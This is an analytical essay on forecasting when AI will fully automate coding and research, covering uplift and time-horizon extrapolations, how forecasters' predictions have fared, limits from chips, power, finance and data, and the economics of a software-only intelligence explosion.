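Forecasters who extend the trend in coding uplift don't have to list every gap. If a model has poor judgment or forgets what it was told, the engineers using it lose time to supervision and repairs, which reduces the uplift. The trend therefore reflects both known and unknown gaps, at least to the extent that they slow engineers down today. Brendan Halstead, who forecasts with Lifland and Kokotajlo, warns that if models' judgment and honesty improve more slowly than their technical skill, those weaknesses could become the main limit and slow the trend.

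In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues made this their favourite method. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they track the amount above 1 and assume that it doubles at a fixed rate:

months needed = doubling time × log₂((uplift required − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and 20x for the Automated Coder. The amount above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.25 doublings. At five months each this takes 21 months and gives May 2028. Other inputs give other dates:

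| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift required | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3.5 months | 20x | May 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2028 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | September 2028 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2029 |
| 2x | 10 months | 20x | Early 2030 |
| 1.2x | 10 months | 20x | Early 2032 |

The requirement is much less of a problem here than it was for time horizons. The group's full model gives 32x, which they lowered to 20x because AI can finish some coding work in less efficient ways than people would. Using 20x instead of 32x changes the date by only four months. The doubling time affects the date most, and it's the input with the weakest evidence.

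Estimates of current uplift vary widely. A METR study from February 2026 found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this was too low, because developers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to join a study where they might have to work without it. Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates in an internal survey in April, with a geometric mean of 4x. But staff at an AI company have reasons to be enthusiastic about its product, and people are poor judges of how long a job would have taken without help. Kokotajlo settled on 2x partly because Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7x for all AI research labour, and the figure for coding alone should be higher.

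The doubling time comes mostly from the same surveys. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the amount above 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues raised the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the model behind the latest answers, was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo raised it to five out of respect for colleagues who thought progress felt slower. He argues that exaggeration by staff matters little unless it has been growing, since always reporting three times the true gain, for instance, would give the same doubling time. But enthusiasm inside the company could easily have grown as its coding product took off, so five months remains a guess, and ten is not absurd.

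METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published at the end of November, provides a better kind of evidence. Researchers asked every participant to make the same fine-tuning script run faster, and randomly assigned each person to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of their own working time. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of the Opus 4.6 group, a speed-up of 1.8x. This speed-up is relative to an older model, not unaided work. If Opus 4.6 had already made people 1.2 times as fast, Fable 5 would make them about 2.2 times as fast, close to Kokotajlo's figure. But this was a pilot with a single task, and running time is the kind of result that a computer can check.

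The group also extrapolated from revenue, as Lifland had once suggested. The leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch index, and the group guessed how much revenue a company would have when it reached the Automated Coder. With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave similar dates, which gave him some confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs for all three and already had a date in mind. The group tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but they admit that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

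### How the AI Futures forecasts have moved

The group became well known through a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. The year in the title was the one they thought most likely. Their medians were later, about 2028 for Kokotajlo and the early 2030s for Lifland. Since then their medians for the Automated Coder have moved in both directions:

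| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | A new model, with lower estimates of how much AI was speeding up research |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Uplift and revenue added as methods |

In December 2025 the group moved its forecast to a later date because it had built a better model, not because of any particular setback in AI. In the new model, the group assumed that AI helps researchers less before it fully automates coding, so the remaining work takes longer. Kokotajlo said that his intuition still pointed to an earlier date and that he was mostly deferring to the model. He put his own shift at about two years. Some readers thought the forecast had slipped by four years, from 2027 to 2031, because they were comparing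 the scenario's most likely year with a median.

The reversal in April 2026 came from new evidence. METR had moved to its current task suite, which showed faster growth, and Opus 4.6 and other new models had stayed on the fast trend. The AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. By the calculation above, that brings a one-year horizon 14 months closer. He also lowered the horizon he requires from three years to one, which brings the date forward by another six months. Together these changes account for nearly all of the move in his median, and they are based on a few months of data from one benchmark and one person's impression of one model.

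The group also compared its scenario with events and found that, by August 2026, reality was moving at about 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which predictions it counted and how it averaged them. At 75%, a development that takes nine months in the scenario takes twelve in reality. If that pace continued, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028.

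An average of this kind can hide large differences between its components. When the group earlier put the pace at 65%, a critic pointed out that benchmark scores and data-centre construction accounted for much of the figure, while uplift, which matters most for the forecast, had reached only 17% of its predicted level. The authors replied that they had since lowered their estimate of uplift at the scenario's starting point, which makes later progress look worse. They also noted that revenue was ahead of the scenario. Their largest miss was public interest in AI, which they had expected to grow much more.

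Uplift no longer seemed to be lagging after METR published its study of Anthropic, which used the company's internal data on training, benchmark scores and staff productivity. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace. Lifland and colleagues converted this into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7x, which is five months ahead of the scenario. In August, Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Greenblatt had expected between 1.15x and 1.3x for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

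In response, the group tried several new extrapolations, this time for the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone. Staff reports of uplift gave mid-2028, and the share of research tasks Anthropic has automated gave late 2027. The group's main model gave February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. Everyone in the group concluded that the milestone would probably arrive in 2027.

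This is a large change to base on one report, most of which outsiders can't check. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR adds that much of the redacted material has several plausible readings. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, broadly accepts the finding but objects to inferring a date for AGI from it. People with long timelines mostly doubt that automating AI research would lead to expertise in every other field, where data may be slow to collect, and the report contains no evidence about whether it would.

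A forecast that can move by a year and a half in four months is uncertain by at least that much. For the Automated Coder, the trends support a median around 2028. It has a substantial chance of arriving in 2027 if METR is right about Anthropic, and in the early 2030s if benchmark progress keeps failing to carry over to real work.

### Who has been right so far?

Most forecasts of AI progress over the past 18 months were too slow. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd reviewed his own predictions, including his March 2025 argument that AGI might well arrive by 2030, along with other people's. Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were also too slow. The heads of AI companies were usually too optimistic, though not wildly. A forecaster who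 expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
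| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median of AI researchers: about 2054 | 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: none by now | None so far |

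Mathematics produced the biggest error. The 2054 date comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The survey question gave the Millennium Prize problems as an example. An OpenAI model seems to have solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, in September 2026, about 28 years early. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, followed in November. Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027, because he expected a wide gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and solving problems that need a new idea.

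Todd traces his other errors to two habits. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend held. He also read benchmark scores as if every percentage point meant the same amount of progress. An early rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, just like a later rise from 10% to 20%, and a forecaster who treats it as a gain of two points will expect far too little next time.

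Experienced forecasters made similar mistakes. In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast for the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, but by March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative. Other expectations were too high. Greenblatt had seen good arguments for an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5's horizon that month was a little over two hours. Todd's forecast that leading AI companies would earn $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 also looks too high.

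Nearly all the forecasts that proved too slow concern tests a computer can mark, or sales to customers who wanted the skills those tests measure. The forecasts about the wider economy have held up. Todd, like most of the other forecasters, correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by now. This is roughly the pattern that the critic of Lifland's argument would have predicted. It supports an earlier date for the Automated Coder more than an earlier date for transformative AI.

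## How many years would shortages of chips, power, money or data cost?

Time horizons, coding uplift and AI revenue all grew while AI companies were multiplying their computing power every year. If the companies can't keep doing that, the dates forecasters get by extending these trends are too early. Many people expect growth in computing power to slow between about 2028 and 2032.

### Why growth may slow around 2030

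Companies use computing power, or compute, to train larger models, give them more practice through reinforcement learning, and run experiments that lead to better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues split the past decade's growth in effective compute into three factors. Each year a dollar bought about 1.5 times as much computation, companies spent about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and algorithms became about three times as efficient. Multiplied together, these factors give growth of about elevenfold a year.

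Spending can't grow 2.5-fold a year for long. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach 100% in about five years.

In March 2025 Benjamin Todd argued that the years up to about 2030 are decisive. He thought companies could afford to keep scaling at the current pace until 2028, when a single training run might cost about $10 billion. Another tenfold increase would take hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, and the one after that trillions. Companies would also run short of researchers to hire. He therefore expected that at some point between 2028 and 2032, either AI would earn enough and help enough with research to keep progress going, or progress would slow a lot. He gave the two outcomes roughly even odds. He estimated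 that if effective compute grew by only 50% a year, an advance like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of two and a half.

The leading companies' compute has also been growing faster than the things it depends on. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, estimated all the growth rates in this table:

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models, since 2020 | 5× |
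| OpenAI's total compute, 2023 to 2025 | 4× |
| Capacity of AI chips sold worldwide, since 2024 | 2.5× |
| Capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle | 1.7× |
| Cash those five companies earn from their operations | 1.23× |

Chip capacity can grow faster than spending indefinitely, because chips keep improving. The other gaps have to close at some point. Training compute grew faster than the companies' total compute partly because training runs got longer, by about 1.4 times a year. Epoch AI estimates that runs will reach their useful limit of about nine months around 2027. Beyond that length, a company does better to wait and start with newer chips and algorithms. OpenAI's compute grew faster than the world's chip supply because the company took a larger share of that supply. The cloud companies' spending grew faster than their income because they invested a larger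 share of that income and then raised money from investors.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argued that compute, investment, data and energy use could all keep growing exponentially until 2030. Epoch thought the most likely causes of an earlier slowdown were nervous investors, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy.

### Chips and memory

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging connects the two. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of the world's most advanced processor production. Manufacturers can make more AI processors by making fewer for phones, but they have almost no suitable packaging or memory capacity to divert, so they have to build more.

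Chip packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. Memory became scarce later. Alderson's *Is the AI compute crunch here?* reports that the price of one common type of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. Alderson expects the shortage to ease in 2028, when new factories open. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, also expected no relief before 2028, according to a quote in Tunguz's *What if we run out of capacity?*

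Despite the shortages, chip supply is growing fast. Epoch AI reported in October that the total capacity of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, which is slower than in 2023, when it grew about sixfold. Broadcom shipped twice as much computing power in Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

The harder limit for the leading companies is their share of the total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Suppose they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's total triples:

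share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

They would have 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. Other companies are growing too, so they will probably run out of room to grow sooner. The five developers with the most compute had a little under half of the total at the end of 2025. If they started at 45% and all grew this fast, they would be using all of it by late 2028. After that they could grow only as fast as chip production, so this limit would slow growth starting between late 2028 and 2031.

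Research also competes with paying customers for chips. Demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). An interviewee in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* says AI companies limit how much subscribers can use and steer them towards smaller models. But companies also get more out of each chip. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

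### Electricity

The power needed to train a leading model has been doubling every year, while the energy efficiency of AI hardware has improved by only about 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI also found that its computing capacity has doubled every seven months.

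Some companies have struggled to find places to install their chips. In October 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned of having "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in" because the company was short of finished buildings with a power supply.

Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI forecast that the largest training runs in 2030 will probably draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts. An earlier Epoch paper projected that, if the trend continued, a 2030 machine would use two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports that Epoch thought the industry could probably supply the chips and the money. Power looked harder to supply, because 9 gigawatts is the output of nine nuclear reactors and no existing industrial site uses that much. Companies could get around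 this by splitting a training run between several sites.

The LEAP panel's forecast implies a much tighter limit. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the worldwide capacity of very large data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030, or only 17% a year. If efficiency also rose 40% a year, the computing power of these sites would grow about 1.6-fold a year, compared with roughly threefold for AI compute in 2025. AI compute could grow faster than the sites' total computing power for a while by taking over capacity now used for other work.

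The panel's figure, from late 2025, is probably too low. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI alone expected to grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to more than ten in 2027. A large power plant takes two or three years to build, so the plants that will supply new data centres in 2028 need to be under construction about now. Lack of power is already delaying individual sites and could limit total growth from about 2028.

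### Money

Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). A company has to pay for a data centre years before it earns the money back. At first the cloud companies could cover this with cash from their other businesses.

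In June, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending at these four companies and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left over after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, The Next Web (2026) reported in July. On Epoch's trends, Alphabet would run out of free cash flow in early 2027 and Meta later that year, but both had run out by late October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026).

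All five companies were still profitable in June, because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its life. But they now need to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep increasing their spending. Alphabet had already raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*.

AI developers have less cash, but they have found ways to borrow against future revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, which the company announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. In the largest deal, investors committed to lend $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy Google's TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which profits when more of these systems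 are installed, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of that $30 billion pays 5.75% interest. Lenders of the other $4.5 billion, who have no such promise and are repaid last, asked for 8.5%.

Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. Lenders are not very worried if they accept 8.5% interest from a young company with no guarantee. But The Information calls capital the primary bottleneck. Nvidia's chief executive estimates that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion. Total investment by 2030 could approach $7 trillion.

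The guarantees also link the companies' finances. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom would lose a customer and have to pay that customer's debts at the same time. The Bank of England warned about this kind of link, calling AI finance "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026). The largest cloud companies were on course to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank said that share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expect, and that trouble in one part of the system could spread more easily. It gave no date for a crisis, and forecasters can't infer one from its warning.

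Financial analysts seem to expect spending to level off. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts it at $777 billion for 2026 and about $1.1 trillion for 2027, then between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. If spending stayed flat and chips' computation per dollar grew about 1.4-fold each year, the capacity sold each year would take about 25 months to double, instead of nine. But analysts have been far too cautious. Their forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, so their flat forecast to 2030 may mostly reflect reluctance to guess.

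Investors could also slow growth without losing faith in AI, simply by waiting for results before they pay for the next expansion. In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, the group argued that this wait gets longer as projects get bigger:

| What the company needs | Compute investment | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
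| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year. Epoch calculated that a developer on OpenAI's path would have $1 trillion worth of compute around 2035, while the trend suggested around 2030.

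Investors haven't waited so far. Epoch's calculation assumed that OpenAI's compute investment would keep growing 2.2-fold a year, but OpenAI's president has since testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. The building times in the table still apply, because OpenAI and Anthropic now spend enough to need very large data centres, new power plants and upgraded chip factories, which take two to three years. Unless lenders pull back earlier, a shortage of money will probably start to slow growth in 2028 or 2029, when another doubling of spending would require about $2 trillion a year.

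### Human text and practice tasks

Developers can run out of text while they still have plenty of chips. They measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A standard approximation is that training takes six operations for each token and each weight that the model uses to process it. If the best results come from a fixed ratio of tokens to weights, then

tokens needed = √(ratio × compute / 6)

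Developers used to train models on about 20 tokens per parameter. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that 240 tokens per active parameter might be better for many current models, which use only a small part of their weights on each token. A training run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations, about eight times as large as Epoch's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, would then need 400 trillion tokens instead of about 115 trillion. Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, held an estimated 240 trillion tokens before 2023, including low-quality text.

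Developers can repeat the same text about five times with little loss, which would stretch the archive to some 1,200 trillion tokens if all of it were usable. The number of tokens needed grows with the square root of compute, so fivefold growth in compute a year raises it by only 2.2 times. A company that needed 400 trillion tokens in 2026 would need 1,200 trillion about 17 months later, in late 2027 or 2028. It would run short earlier if it threw out most of the junk, as developers do.

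A data shortage alone will probably cause little delay, because much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past the shortage fairly smoothly by training AI on data it generates for itself, in simulations and in the real world.

Reinforcement learning instead needs practice tasks whose results a computer can check. These can be expensive, because somebody has to design each task and write the program that marks it. If building a task takes as long as doing it, and skilled labour costs $100 an hour, then 10,000 one-hour tasks would cost $1 million, the same number of one-month tasks $167 million, and of one-year tasks $2 billion. These prices are illustrative, but even $2 billion is 4% of OpenAI's planned spending on compute in 2026. AI can also write many of the tasks.

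Developers can probably afford to keep building harder practice tasks until models can do projects that take a year. Spending more on tasks does little, however, to solve the separate problem of work that no program can grade.

### How slower growth in compute delays AI

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how much a slowdown in compute would slow the growth of METR's time horizon. Their argument has four steps:

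1. The time horizon depends on effective compute (training compute × efficiency of the algorithms). Each 1% increase in effective compute raises the horizon by a fixed percentage, γ.
2. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments. As good ideas get harder to find, they need ever more compute to keep up the same pace. In the long run, the growth rate of efficiency settles at a fixed multiple, *r*, of the growth rate of compute for experiments.
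3. Companies split their compute between training and experiments in steady proportions, so both grow at the same rate as the total.
4. Combining these gives:

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + *r*) × growth of compute

Since γ and *r* are constants, the time horizon's doubling rate is proportional to that of compute. If a company goes from quadrupling its compute every year to doubling it, compute doubles half as often, so the time horizon takes twice as long to double.

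Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant because compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. They also checked this with two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use the same algorithms. A single value of γ explained about 91% of the variation in time horizons within the families, and 95% after adjusting for how efficiently the developers had used their compute. The largest models did slightly worse than a constant γ implies.

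For a worked example, suppose that a milestone is eight doublings away and each doubling takes four months. On the current trend it arrives in 32 months. Now suppose that the growth of compute halves after the first year. Three doublings are complete by then, and the other five take eight months each, so the milestone arrives after 12 + 40 = 52 months, a delay of 20 months. A milestone only four doublings away would come after 20 months instead of 16. One that is 16 doublings away would take 116 months instead of 64. The near milestone loses four months and the distant one more than four years, because a larger part of the distant one's path comes after the slowdown:

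delay = time left when growth slows × (old growth / new growth − 1)

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported in the press in September 2025. OpenAI's compute would keep growing at about the old rate until 2028, and then growth would slow. They assumed that growth would stay at its 2029–2030 rate afterwards, and that chips would keep improving as fast as they had since 2018. On these assumptions, the slowdown would delay the date when AI can do one-month tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. An 80% success rate would be delayed longer, by seven years, because it is further off and more of the doublings in task length needed to reach it fall in the slow period.

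AI has progressed faster than their starting point assumed. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours in May 2026. Sixteen hours is 3.4 doublings short of a 167-hour working month. AI would reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in mid-2027 if the horizon doubles every four months, or in early 2028 if it doubles every 196 days, METR's long-run pace. In either case, a slowdown that starts in 2028 would barely delay this milestone.

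The 80% horizon was about three hours in May 2026, so it has further to grow. The table starts from there and shows what happens if a company's compute quadruples every year until the end of 2027 and then grows more slowly. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would only match recent growth in chip supply. Twofold growth is half the earlier rate, and 1.4-fold growth is roughly what better chips would provide if spending stayed flat.

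| 80% horizon and doubling time | No slowdown | 2.5× a year | 2× a year | 1.4× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month, 4 months | April 2028 | May 2028 | July 2028 | February 2029 |
| One year, 4 months | June 2029 | March 2030 | Late 2030 | Early 2034 |
| One year, 196 days | May 2031 | Early 2033 | September 2034 | Late 2041 |
| 125 years, 4 months | October 2031 | September 2033 | July 2035 | 2043 |

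The seven-year delay for one-month tasks at 80% has therefore shrunk to between one and ten months at the recent pace of progress. At the slower pace of 196 days per doubling, the trend date is June 2029, and halved growth would delay that date by almost a year and a half. The slowdown's start date matters just as much. If the slowdown began in 2029 instead of 2028, halved growth would delay the one-year horizon in the second row by about five months instead of 18.

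The model could underestimate or overestimate progress. In the data on OpenAI up to 2025, compute and the time horizon grew at almost the same rate. Since then, the horizon has been doubling about three times a year while OpenAI's compute doubled twice a year, so something other than total compute must have helped. If the cause was a one-off shift of compute into reinforcement learning, the old relationship should return. If AI has started to speed up research, the model will keep underestimating progress.

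Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which extra compute brings gradually smaller gains, as results from their largest models suggested might happen. In this version, the point at which AI can complete one-week tasks with 50% success is delayed by seven years instead of two. But METR measured a 16-hour horizon in May, and a 40-hour working week is only 1.3 doublings beyond that, so this version already looks too pessimistic.

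The most disputed assumption is that compute, not researchers' labour, limits the search for better algorithms. Accounting for growth in the human workforce makes little difference. With estimates for OpenAI's staff included, halving the growth of compute slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The assumption matters much more if AI can do the research itself, and Whitfill and colleagues say their model would stop applying once runaway progress in software began.

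Figures from Genewein and colleagues give an idea of the delay if spending on hardware stopped growing while chips kept improving 1.5-fold a year. If algorithms still became three times as efficient each year, effective compute would grow at 62% of its old pace, and three years of progress would take just under five. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to compute, the pace would drop to 31%, and the same progress would take almost ten years.

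Compute constraints would probably delay milestones that current trends put in 2028, including the Automated Coder on its median forecast, by a few months at most. The middle columns of the table seem more plausible than the last, because analysts have badly underestimated spending. If compute grows 2 to 2.5-fold a year from 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2030 would slip by one to two years, and one due at the start of 2035 by about three and a half to seven.

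### Taiwan and other sudden shocks

A war over Taiwan could stop the supply of AI chips almost overnight, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading ones. When Todd made his argument in 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan before 2030. Todd expected an invasion to destroy most of TSMC's factories there and halt the supply of new AI chips. Companies could still use the chips they had, and he thought an emergency effort to build factories in the United States could restore supply within a couple of years. He estimated that a conflict could delay AI by several years and push AGI into the early 2030s. He also noted that a war with China might lead to enormous government investment in AI.

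Two years looks optimistic for a full recovery, given that Epoch allows four to five years for a new advanced factory, although TSMC's existing site in Arizona would help. The world's AI compute tripled in 2025. At that rate, a one-year halt in supply would leave companies with a third of the compute they had expected, and a two-year halt would leave them with a ninth. Better algorithms would make up for some of this. A delay of two to five years therefore seems reasonable if an invasion happens.

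At a 25% chance, that gives an average delay of six to 15 months. The actual delay is unlikely to be close to that, because there would be a 75% chance of no delay. Nearly two of the five years that the Metaculus forecast covered have passed without an invasion, so the chance of one before 2030 should now be lower unless tensions have risen.

Economic shocks are even harder to predict. In spring 2025, a participant in a discussion of *AI 2027* expected American tariffs to cause a recession and slow AI progress for at least a year, possibly four or five. Another participant persuaded the first that the tariffs themselves would matter only slightly, though the first still worried about a recession. The cloud companies' capital spending rose from $241 billion in 2024 to $416 billion in 2025, by Vanguard's figures, and then nearly doubled in 2026.

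## Could AI that does AI research cancel the delays?

Whitfill and colleagues projected long delays partly because they assumed that chips, not researchers, limit the search for better algorithms. If AI can do the research well, a company could get more out of the chips it already has. In the extreme case, AI would improve its own software faster and faster without new hardware. Forecasters call this a software-only intelligence explosion.

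### When the loop runs away

Better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find further improvements. But good ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more work than the last. The balance depends on the return to research:

*r* = doublings of software efficiency / doublings of research effort

Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Each doubling of efficiency then doubles the AI workforce, while the next doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work:

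time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/*r*) / 2

If *r* is 2, the work grows by 41% and the workforce by 100%, so the next doubling takes 71% as long. If *r* is 0.5, the work quadruples and the next doubling takes twice as long. The table starts from a first doubling of six months:

| Return (*r*) | Months for each of the first five doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 17 months |
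| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 months |
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 | 15.5 years |

Progress therefore speeds up only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles efficiency. With *r* at 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings of efficiency within 21 months. That can't happen, and Genewein and colleagues expect any such curve to flatten into an S-shape, though nobody knows when. With *r* at 0.5, a company still gets a burst of progress when thousands of AI researchers start work, but the burst fades.

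In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that *r* is about 1, which is the threshold. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have research staff and computing power for experiments.

But AI doesn't do all the research yet, so they also had to estimate how much a better model helps. In their data, making algorithms about 15% more efficient raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by one point. For the loop to sustain itself, that extra point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

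The actual gain seems to have been about 9% per point since early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues calculated this by spreading the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported over a 16-point rise in the index. They think fourfold is too high, but they also think the gain per point has been rising, so the average may understate the current gain.

A loop below the threshold for an explosion could still shorten many delays. At 9%, when the threshold is 15%, each improvement leads to another 0.6 of an improvement, which leads to another 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5. If a company kept adding people and chips at the usual rate, its algorithms would eventually improve about 2.5 times as fast as they would without AI's help.

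The loop can also stall because AI helps with only part of the work. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, making one of them free only doubles overall efficiency. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a similar problem in research, where tasks that only people can do hold back the rest. It leaves out experiments' need for chips, which is the main reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion is possible.

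### Can more researchers make up for a lack of chips?

Even a million AI researchers would have to test their ideas. Ege Erdil, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, thought that the need for experiments and data would hold back software progress long before any runaway acceleration. He also doubted that AI would be able to do research much earlier than other remote jobs, because research is messier than writing code and interpreting results. He argued that most important software advances work only at large scale, so progress should slow if companies can't keep building bigger models. He gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while computing power no more than doubled. He admitted these arguments were not very strong.

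His point about experiments depends on how easily researchers can replace chips. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Above 1, careful thought can stand in for experiments, and below 1, research needs both. The table shows what happens to research output if a company gets 100 times as many researchers and no more chips, assuming that the two inputs matter equally at the start:

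| σ | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0 | None |

If σ is below 1, even unlimited researchers produce only a limited gain. A runaway loop would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, and in that case a fixed team of people could start one too.

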